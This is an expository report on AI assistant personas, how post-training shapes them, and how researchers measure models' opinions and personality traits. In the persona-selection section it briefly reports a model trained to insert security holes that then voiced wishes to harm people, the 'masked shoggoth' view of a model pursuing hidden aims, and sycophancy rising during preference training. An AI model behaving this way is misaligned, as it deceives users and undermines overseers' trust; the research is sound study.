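# The character of AI assistants and how it affects the opinions measured from them

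## What an assistant's character is and how a model's opinions are measured

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model, a neural network that produces text, which its developer has trained to converse as a particular character. That character is usually polite, knowledgeable and eager to help, and its tone and judgement stay similar from one subject to the next. The same network could also write in the voice of many other kinds of people. The choice of character matters when someone asks the model for an opinion, such as whether gun laws should be stricter or how worrying climate change is.

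Researchers put such questions to language models for two main reasons. Some want to know what slant a widely used assistant brings to its conversations. Others want to use the model in place of human respondents, perhaps to pilot a survey, so they need its answers to vary as people's do. Both groups have to account for the assistant's character. Researchers have recently tested whether assistants from different developers have come to share much the same character, how far that character shifts and narrows the measured opinions and sentiment, and whether these effects can be corrected.

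### How a model learns to write as many people

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. People wrote most of the training text, and knowing what sort of person is writing makes it much easier to predict what comes next.

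Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated the effect with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes a different set, and type O believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, whose type is not labeled. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long. Of the articles that the network then generated, 31 percent were consistent with a type A author, 33 percent with type B, and the rest only with type O. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas fixed that state at its average over type A articles, the network produced type A propositions 89 percent of the time. The network had learned the three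 types of author, and its articles as a whole did not express one consistent set of beliefs.

Internet text is very different from a closed world of logical propositions, and Andreas concedes that real models infer who wrote a text much less cleanly. But Andreas also describes a similar result with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track, with 92 percent accuracy, whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that unit high or low controlled whether the generated reviews were favourable.

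In this literature, a persona is any character that a language model can write or answer as, whether training, a prompt or the context brings it out. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict behaviour.

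A base model starts a conversation without having settled on a persona. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares this to a game of twenty questions, building on an earlier account by the pseudonymous writer janus, who described language models as simulators of characters. When a user asks a model to think of an object and then tries to guess it, the model answers without having picked one. It generates answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the user asks it to produce the final reveal again, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. On this account, each line of dialogue similarly rules out some of the characters who could be speaking.

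### How post-training makes one character the default

A prompt alone can make a base model act as a rough assistant. If the prompt describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue, the most plausible continuation is a helpful reply. Developers go further and change the network itself, training the base model to be an assistant. This later training is called post-training, and it commonly has three stages.

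In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses token by token, as in pretraining. The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The common variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that DPO does not need the separate reward model that older methods used. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model that imitates human judgements or from a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct.

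With all of these methods, the character comes from the examples and the preferences, which a developer can choose with a character in mind. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the first open recipe for doing so. For each of 11 characters, from humorous to malevolent, the researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person. A larger model, with those statements in its prompt, wrote the preferred responses; the smaller model under training wrote the rejected ones without them. After DPO, the smaller model produced 12,000 passages of self-description and conversation with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those as well. They did this with three small assistants from different developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The average rank correlation between the three models' preferences for which traits to show rose from a moderate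 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards. Training towards a shared target can evidently give models from different developers more similar characters, at least at this size.

Training can also produce traits that nobody intended. The developer of the open model Olmo 3 releases a copy from every stage of post-training, which lets researchers trace a trait to the stage where it appears. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreement that serves to please the user) more than doubles at the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage, and the increase persists through reinforcement learning.

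The same releases show at which stages of training variety is lost. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. Olmo 3 Think, which learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and hardly any later. Olmo 3 Instruct, with broader training data, lost 38 percent at that stage and another 23 percent in DPO. Think ended with 38 percent of the original variety and Instruct with 34 percent, whereas versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent on average. The responses were free text, much of it mathematics and code, where some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Think lost 78 percent on PRISM, a set of prompts that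 includes contested questions of value, where wrong answers explain less of the loss.

Post-training produces an assistant character, which is the persona a deployed model uses unless someone asks for a different one.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, three researchers at Anthropic named this idea and made it more precise. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus and Shanahan's group, and add an account of how training selects the character.

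The formal statement in *the persona selection model* has four parts. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about what the assistant in a dialogue is like. Each training example then acts as evidence: if the assistant gave response *y* to prompt *x*, hypotheses that predicted *y* gain weight and the others lose it. What remains is still a distribution, so chance and context continue to affect which version of the assistant appears. Lastly, the assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the deployed system behaves. The second step has the shape of Bayes' rule:

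weight of persona *c* after training ∝ weight of *c* before training × probability that *c* would give each of the training responses

The persona account explains some otherwise strange results. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and its answers to other questions began to read as if they came from the nineteenth century. It even gave the number of US states as 38. Another model, trained to slip security holes into code, later produced statements about wanting to harm people. On this account, the training examples carried information about who was speaking, and the models generalised to how that kind of speaker would answer other questions.

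Most of these cases were known before the theory had a name, and a theory that explains results afterwards can fit too many outcomes. Careless programmers presumably write most insecure code, so if the second model had stayed benign, a persona explanation could have fit that result too. The bird names are stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of a persona explanation that would have predicted no change of century. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) looked inside the networks and found that base models encode emotion as detectably as their post-trained versions do, which fits the claim that post-training reuses what was already there. This finding does not show that the character governs the assistant's behaviour.

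Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and they set out a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop. An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that learns in post-training which persona to bring forward and so pursues a goal that none of the personas has. Their evidence does not settle which view is right. However, in a coin-flip test, the assistant's preferences influenced text written in the user's voice, which counts against treating the trained model as a pure predictor. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter summary, adds that heavier post-training may make future models less like personas.

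Studying a model's opinions requires only a modest version of the theory, in which the assistant's character affects its answers and may vary with context. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the assistant as a privileged persona within a repertoire that remains after post-training. A questionnaire therefore samples whichever version of the assistant its wording brings out.

### What a measured opinion is

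A measured opinion is the pattern of answers that a particular model gives to a particular question, under a given prompt and way of reading the answer. A model can have one without believing anything. A measured opinion is usually an answer distribution, which is the share of probability or of repeated answers that falls on each option.

Systematic comparison of the distributions of models' answers with those of survey respondents began with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), though others had already prompted models to imitate voters. The researchers put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. They say in a footnote that they do not regard the models as having opinions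 of their own. Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was. Researchers still use the method, although those models are long obsolete.

We need a measure of distance to tell which of two distributions is closer to a third. For example, a hypothetical survey might ask how worried people are about some problem and offer four options, from "very" (1) to "not at all" (4).

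| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean position | Total variation from people | Wasserstein from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 1.95 | – | – |
| Narrow model | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Shifted model | 10% | 15% | 35% | 40% | 3.05 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the narrow model, the differences are 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.10, which add up to 1.10, so the distance is 0.55. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The order of the options doesn't affect it, so if everyone answered "very", a model that always answered "fairly" and one that always answered "not at all" would both score 1.

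Wasserstein distance does take the order into account. If the people's answers are piles of earth, it is the least work needed to rearrange them into the model's answers, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. To match the narrow model, 0.35 moves one step up from option 1 to option 2, 0.10 moves one step down from option 3, and 0.10 moves two steps down from option 4, for a total of 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.65. By convention, every step counts as equally long. The measure makes no sense for options without an order, such as political parties, where total variation is the usual choice.

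The narrow model's mean is 2.00 and the public's is 1.95, so comparing only the means would miss that the model gives almost no "very worried" or "not worried at all" answers. The Wasserstein distance adds the 0.35 from moving answers up the scale to the 0.30 from moving them down, while in the means these cancel to a difference of 0.05. The shifted model's answers are as spread out as the public's but in the wrong place on the scale. All the movement is in one direction, so its Wasserstein distance of 1.10 equals the difference between the means. The two distances rank the two models in opposite order.

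A character can move a model's average answer, remove the spread in its answers, or both. Default collapse is the loss of spread that occurs when a model's unprompted answers gather on one perspective. Santurkar and colleagues saw both effects in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups.

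### Three ways of reading the answer

Santurkar's group read answers from first-token probabilities. The researcher shows the model a question with lettered options, looks up the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. This takes a single pass and involves no sampling error, but research reviewed in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) found that models favour certain option labels whatever the labels stand for, and that the most likely letter often differs from the answer the model gives when it writes freely. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistent the answers of ten open-weight models were when the options were relabelled or reordered. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the larger models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.76 when they answered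 in free text and then classified what they had written.

The second way to measure an opinion is to collect several free-text answers to the same question and sort them into the options, usually with another model as judge. This is closer to how people use assistants, and it can give different results. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had models rate government restrictions on rights from 1 to 5 and also discuss them in a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then placed on the same scale. On 20 scenarios that four people had also judged, no model's numerical ratings differed significantly from the people's, but the paragraphs from nine of the eleven models did, mostly by endorsing restrictions more readily. Four people is a small group to compare against, and sorting the paragraphs takes judgement. Two human annotators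 chose the same category for only 56 percent of a sample of paragraphs, though they were within one point of each other on 95 percent. Small samples also add noise. Samway's group collected five paragraphs per question, so the share in any category can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

Both methods yield a behaviour distribution, which records how the model answers. The third method has the model write down percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares base and post-trained models as simulators of opinion, uses a prompt that names a demographic group and requests a whole-number percentage for each option, adding up to 100. The result is a stated distribution, an estimate of how other people would answer. A model could answer every question as a moderate liberal and still estimate quite accurately how conservatives vote.

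In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) measured how much results can differ between methods. They asked models to match the answers of particular groups and scored the error as total variation distance. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.229 on average. Its token probabilities were off by 0.550, worse than the 0.363 error from giving every option an equal share. Ahnert and colleagues likewise found that stated distributions matched those of human subgroups best across four political surveys in the United States and Germany.

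A narrow answer distribution is weak evidence about the assistant's character if it comes from token probabilities alone, so it doesn't establish that the character suppresses what the model knows about people. A post-trained model's token probabilities can be too concentrated on one answer even when no opinion is involved. In another experiment, Meister and colleagues told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figure in the prompt, although the models could state the right percentages and write out a string of 30 flips in about the right proportions. When the researchers flattened GPT-4's token probabilities with a standard adjustment, its error on the opinion questions fell from 0.550 to 0.273. The evidence about character is much stronger when a researcher changes only the character, keeps the question and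 the method of reading answers fixed, and finds that the answers change.

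## Nine assistants ranked on 144 character traits

A researcher who polls nine assistants from nine developers can reasonably treat them as nine respondents only if their characters differ. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) compared nine assistants available in early 2026 and concluded that most developers have settled on much the same systematic, analytical and uncontroversial personality, often at the expense of creative expression. The rankings agree strongly, but it is harder to say how much of that agreement comes from a shared character and how much would appear in any sensible set of assistants.

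### A choice between two traits

Maiya and colleagues devised the method to check whether their character training had worked. A system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message) lists two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructs the model to adopt one for the rest of the conversation without saying which. The model then answers a user, and a second model, the judge, decides which of the two traits the answer shows. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference. Researchers infer the model's preferences from its choices, so they need not rely on its description of itself.

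Krishna and colleagues used 144 traits from the same list and ran 10,256 trials per model, almost one for each of the 10,296 possible pairs. Each trait came up about 142 times per model. The nine models were GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 VL 235B, Ministral 14B and Trinity Mini. The judge was GLM-4.5 Air, an open-weight model.

The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each time the judge picks one trait over another, the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more of them if the win was unexpected. The ratings then predict how often trait A will beat trait B:

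probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A neutral trait has a rating of 1000. GPT-5.1's ratings for the 17 traits that the researchers classed as creative, among them "poetic", "playful" and "sarcastic", averaged 757. On the standard scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, GPT-5.1 would choose a trait rated 757 over a neutral one about 20 percent of the time. Points only pass from one trait to another, so the average rating never changes. A rating therefore measures a trait's standing against the rest of the list, not how poetic a model's answers usually are.

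### Agreement at the ends of the list

To compare two models, the researchers ranked the traits by each model's ratings and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.763 over the 36 pairs of models, ranging from 0.636 for Qwen3 and Trinity Mini to 0.906 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Before character training, the three small models that Maiya's group tested with nearly the same list had an average correlation of only 0.44.

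The agreement is uneven along the list. For each trait, the researchers took the standard deviation of its nine ranks:

| Average rank of the trait | Mean standard deviation of its rank (places) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
| 101–144 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

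Six of the nine models ranked "structured" first, and the other three ranked it second, sixth and ninth. Every model ranked "foolish" and "sycophantic" among its bottom 15, though the models agree less closely about the bottom of the list than about the top. They differ most over style. Across the models, the standard deviation in rank is 36.8 places for "poetic" and 31.1 for "playful". Random rankings would give a standard deviation of about 40 for every trait, so the models hardly agree on "poetic", but they agree a fair amount on the typical trait in the middle band.

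Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A trait can't have an average rank near the top unless nearly every model ranks it high. In the middle, many traits have similar ratings, so a small difference in rating moves a trait many places. With 142 trials per trait, the rating of a trait in the middle has a standard error of about 30 Elo points from chance alone.

The researchers also ran the trials on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder and more mechanical. The trait ranks are consistent with that complaint. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th, the largest drop of any trait, and "enthusiastic" fell 47 places. "Patient" rose from 79th to 17th, and "structured" rose from 9th to 1st.

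Even so, the two OpenAI models' rankings correlate at 0.831, which is high but lower than the 0.906 between GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On this test, GPT-5.1 is more like a rival's assistant of its own generation than like its predecessor. Krishna's group think it highly likely that the two OpenAI models share a base model. If they do, the difference between them comes mainly from later training.

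### How far the ranking supports a narrow character

The list mixes traits that anyone would want in an assistant with traits that nobody would, such as "foolish", and separating the two is enough to produce a high correlation between models' rankings. If two models agreed only on which 72 traits belong in the better half, and ordered the traits within each half at random, their rank correlation would still average 0.75, because three quarters of the variance in a ranking lies between its two halves. That is close to the mean of 0.763 that Krishna's group found.

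The nine models agree on more than which half of the list a trait belongs in. If each model ordered the traits within each half at random, even the leading traits would vary by about 20 places from model to model, but the top 20 vary by only 9. So the evidence for a shared character is strongest at the top of the list, where the models repeatedly favour order and precision over other qualities an assistant might reasonably show. However, nobody gave people the same choices, and a person helping a stranger with a spreadsheet would probably also choose a methodical manner over a mystical one without hesitating.

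The judge could also have produced some of the agreement. GLM-4.5 Air judged every trial, so any bias in its judgments affected all nine rankings. If it tends to label any well-organised answer "structured", whichever trait the answering model was trying to express, the nine assistants will look more alike than they are. Krishna's group chose it as a relatively unbiased base model, but they acknowledge in a footnote that models without any instruction training are hard to find. They don't report using a second judge or checking the judgments against those of human readers.

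The paper's finding that the Grok, Qwen and Ministral models are more creative than the rest is weaker still. These models' ratings for creative traits are closer to the neutral 1000, but so are their ratings for all other traits. Across the nine models, the correlation between creativity and how tightly a model's ratings cluster around 1000 is 0.87. The method would also count a model as creative if it followed the instruction carelessly or if the judge could not tell its answers apart, because its ratings would then be near 1000 for every trait.

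Each trial covered a single exchange, and an assistant's character can shift as a conversation goes on. To save money, the researchers mostly used smaller or cheaper models (Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5, for example), assuming that a developer's models behave alike. Newer models have since superseded those tested.

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) is the closest thing to a repetition on newer models. Yazan took 32 qualities from psychological questionnaires about the self and asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B which of two a future update should improve, covering every pair in both orders. All the qualities were favourable, so the models could not agree just by rejecting bad ones such as "foolish". All four still put the self-esteem group last, and they chose pride in only 9.7 percent of its comparisons. They agreed much less about the top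 qualities. They chose honesty 84 percent of the time on average, but the highest and lowest of the four models were 48 percentage points apart, and for helpfulness the gap was 45.

These are stated wishes about a future self, which may differ from the traits a model shows. Yazan also found that nearly half of the clear choices by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 flipped when the two options changed places. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which had models choose between tasks they then had to carry out, found large position biases in several models and removed them from its Elo scores. Krishna's group reports no such correction. If the order of the two traits was random, a position bias would have added noise to the rankings but would not have created agreement.

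### Traits in ordinary answers

Telling a model to adopt a trait shows which one it picks when it has to choose. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for traits in answers to ordinary requests. The study gave ten versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged how each answer compared with GPT-4o's on 40 traits.

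Their score, called strength, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no detectable difference from GPT-4o. If a trait is relevant to every pair of answers, and the judge finds more of it in the tested model's answer 80 percent of the time, the strength is 0.6. If it is relevant to only half of the pairs, the strength is 0.3. The table gives the earliest and latest version tested in each family:

| Trait, compared with GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Opus 4.7 | GPT-5-Chat → GPT-5.3-Chat | Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro |
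|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments the user's question | −0.07 → −0.01 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.55 → 0.03 |
| Uses more bold and italics | −0.42 → 0.34 | 0.69 → −0.43 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| Is more verbose | −0.26 → 0.09 | 0.23 → −0.58 | 0.74 → 0.59 |

The gap between the highest and lowest family shrank from 0.62 to 0.04 on compliments, barely changed on bold text, and grew from 1.00 to 1.17 on length. Developers seem to have converged on not flattering the user, which fits the low rank of "sycophantic" in the trait trials, but their assistants' answers still differ quite a bit in length and use of bold text.

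The two methods can also give conflicting results for a single model. "Structured" rose to first place in GPT-5.1's trait choices, but GPT-5.1-Chat's ordinary answers had much less structured formatting than GPT-4o's, with a strength of −0.63. A structured character doesn't necessarily mean more headings and lists, and the version in ChatGPT may differ from the one Krishna's group tested. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to read the trait ranking as a description of everyday behaviour.

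Findeis and colleagues also repeated the comparisons with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge to measure how much the choice of judge matters. The contrasts in the table held, but other results did not. With Gemini as the judge, GPT-5.1-Chat was no more casual than GPT-4o (0.03), but with Claude it was far more casual (0.63). Changing the judge typically moved the difference between two families on one trait by around 0.1, and by 0.54 at most.

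### Similar answers to open questions

Assistants might also show a shared character in how they respond to requests that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 such requests, taken from real conversations, to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers from each. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. They measured the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

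For the 25 models described in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models.

The similarity of about 0.1 between answers to unrelated requests is too low a baseline for those figures, because any two people answering the same request would exceed it by staying on the subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) obtained the answers of 43 of the models and compared pairs that addressed the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between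 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang's group treated as a sign of convergence. In the original figures, 61 percent of all pairs answering the same request exceeded 0.8. Some similarity therefore remains beyond what the shared subject explains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also compare the count of eight models with two extremes. The count would be 1 if the models had nothing in common and about 22 if they were impossible to tell apart. They also tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

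They accept that the answers are concentrated. In their own sample of 15 models, 80 percent of the metaphors about time involved a river. When a prompt cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent, averaged over twelve topics. Some of the sameness therefore depends on the persona, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

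*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used no embeddings and compared models with people. Parikh asked 105 models, including some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one word in each of 96 categories, eight times per category. Asked to name a tree, they said "oak" 95 percent of the time. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with American students' first responses, collected around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The gap is wide, although the tasks don't match exactly because the students were listing as many examples as they could.

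*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compares the judgements of 26 models and 500 people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how long a police traffic stop should take. The models' answers broadly tracked the people's but varied less.

It is less clear whether assistants are still growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and grouped the models into nine periods by release date. Within each period, they measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers from different developers' models. When the models were asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the same 100 open-ended requests that Jiang's group used, it fell only from about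 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each developer, and the trend was downward every time.

That exercise shows the trend does not depend on the choice of models, but it can't rule out other explanations, such as the growing number of developers in later periods. For the unusual uses, the researchers also compared each model's whole list as one text, so lists may have counted as similar because of their length or layout rather than their ideas.

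Parikh's exact matches show no general trend when small and large models are considered separately. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases gave more conventional answers, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models moved away from the consensus. Answers can also vary with a model's size or price tier. Claude Fable 5 gave distinctly less conventional answers than Claude Sonnet 5, which weakens the assumption that a cheap model can represent its developer's whole range.

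### What could make assistants alike

Krishna's group call the convergence "overdetermined" because developers train on similar text, recruit annotators from overlapping pools and work under similar safety constraints. The trait study tests none of these explanations, and the other evidence is more relevant to some than to others.

Some experimental evidence supports shared training text as an explanation, at least for one-word answers. Parikh gave the base models behind four open releases about six of the panel's most popular answers in each category. Each base model ranked the panel's favourite first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. Post-training then made the models give that answer more often. The favourite made up 23 percent of the answers from the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B, 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and 57 percent at the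 end of training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) tracked the similarity of longer answers through the training stages of two open model families. It also traces the similarity to the base models and finds that fine-tuning amplifies it.

Post-training does not have to narrow a model's answers this much. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 share a base model, but one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories and the other in only 7.

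The evidence about annotators is correlational. Findeis and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena favour longer answers with more structured formatting. In a second dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all preferred the wordier answer, with the weakest preference among experts and the strongest in GPT-4 Turbo. Developers who train on such judgements would get much the same signal whoever supplied them. They can choose not to follow it, as OpenAI evidently did with GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat, whose answers became shorter and plainer.

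Copying is another possible explanation. Developers sometimes train a model on another model's output, and the web now contains a lot of machine-written text. Jiang's group and the three-year study both suggest this, but outsiders can't check it for models whose training data is secret.

Maiya's group ran the clearest experiment so far on character itself. After three small models were trained towards a single character, they agreed more closely (0.87) than Krishna's nine. It is unknown whether the large developers have in effect been training towards the same character, and none of these studies varied a model's safety aims while keeping the rest of its training fixed. Running the trait ranking on every saved stage of an open model, as Parikh did with single words, would at least show when the preference for "structured" over "poetic" appears.

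## Personality questionnaires given to assistants

The trait trials inferred an assistant's character from the traits it chose to show. A more direct method is to have the assistant describe itself by answering a questionnaire written for people. Most researchers use a Big Five inventory, which measures the broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a low score means emotional stability). The respondent rates statements such as "I worry about things", usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score for each dimension is the average across its statements.

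Assistants describe themselves favourably on these tests. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports the average scores of three OpenAI models over 20 repetitions of the Big Five Inventory, next to those of a human sample:

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
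| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

On every dimension except extraversion, GPT-5 differs from the average person in the flattering direction, by between 0.8 and 1.6 human standard deviations.

Körner, Osterholz and Egloff found much the same with models from several developers, in a 2026 study summarised in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* They questioned seven models, ranging from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5, in German ten times each and compared the answers with those of 70 people. The models presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did, and their profiles were fairly stable from one run to the next. Models and people also wrote about their interests,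 their hopes and how they behave under stress. Ten human raters judged each writer's personality from the text and tended to score the models higher on every trait, so the models' favourable profiles aren't limited to questionnaire answers. However, the raters could tell whether a model or a person had written a text 83 percent of the time, so their expectations of chatbots may have influenced their scores.

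### The same assistant in another language

A model's self-description can change with the language of the test. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* reports on a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* that gave five assistants a 60-item Big Five inventory in English and in Chinese, 30 times each. GPT-4o's openness score was 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese. This 0.71-point difference is about as large as the standard deviation among the people in the table, although they took a different version of the test.

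Translation could explain some of the change, since an item and its translation may differ slightly in meaning. Bilingual people also score differently in their two languages. The persona account from earlier in the report offers another explanation, that Chinese text makes a different sort of speaker more likely. Translation cannot explain a result in UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, which found that ChatGPT's measured personality also changed when it conversed with English speakers from different countries, and that it took on stereotypes of each country.

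### Agreement bias and socially desirable answers

A respondent can produce a consistent score without having the trait. One possible cause is agreement bias, or acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Another is socially desirable answering, the tendency to pick answers that make the respondent look good.

Questionnaire writers guard against agreement bias with reverse-keyed items, for which agreement counts towards the low end of the trait. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. To score the second item, the researcher subtracts the rating from 6. Three hypothetical respondents show what the pair can detect:

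| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Second item after reversal | Neuroticism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Wants to look good | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A respondent who agrees with everything would seem anxious on a test whose items all describe worrying, and calm on a test whose items all describe not worrying. If a test includes both kinds, the bias cancels out and the score lands in the middle. Including both does not reveal a respondent who wants to look good, because that respondent gives the same answers as someone who never worries.

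Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this logic into a test. They treat each rating as the sum of three parts, plus noise:

rating = midpoint of the scale ± (trait − midpoint) + response bias

The sign is plus for ordinary items and minus for reverse-keyed ones. The correlation *ρ* between respondents' average ratings on the two kinds of item will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who rate one kind higher will rate the other lower. It will be positive if they differ mainly in response bias. The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + *ρ*) / 2.

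Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 post-trained models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation between answers to items that describe the trait and items that describe its opposite was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounts for 9 percent of the variation among people and 84 percent among models. Across all five dimensions, the shares are 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so agreement bias is only part of the problem. The researchers call both tendencies "response bias", and they doubt that training models to please users explains it.

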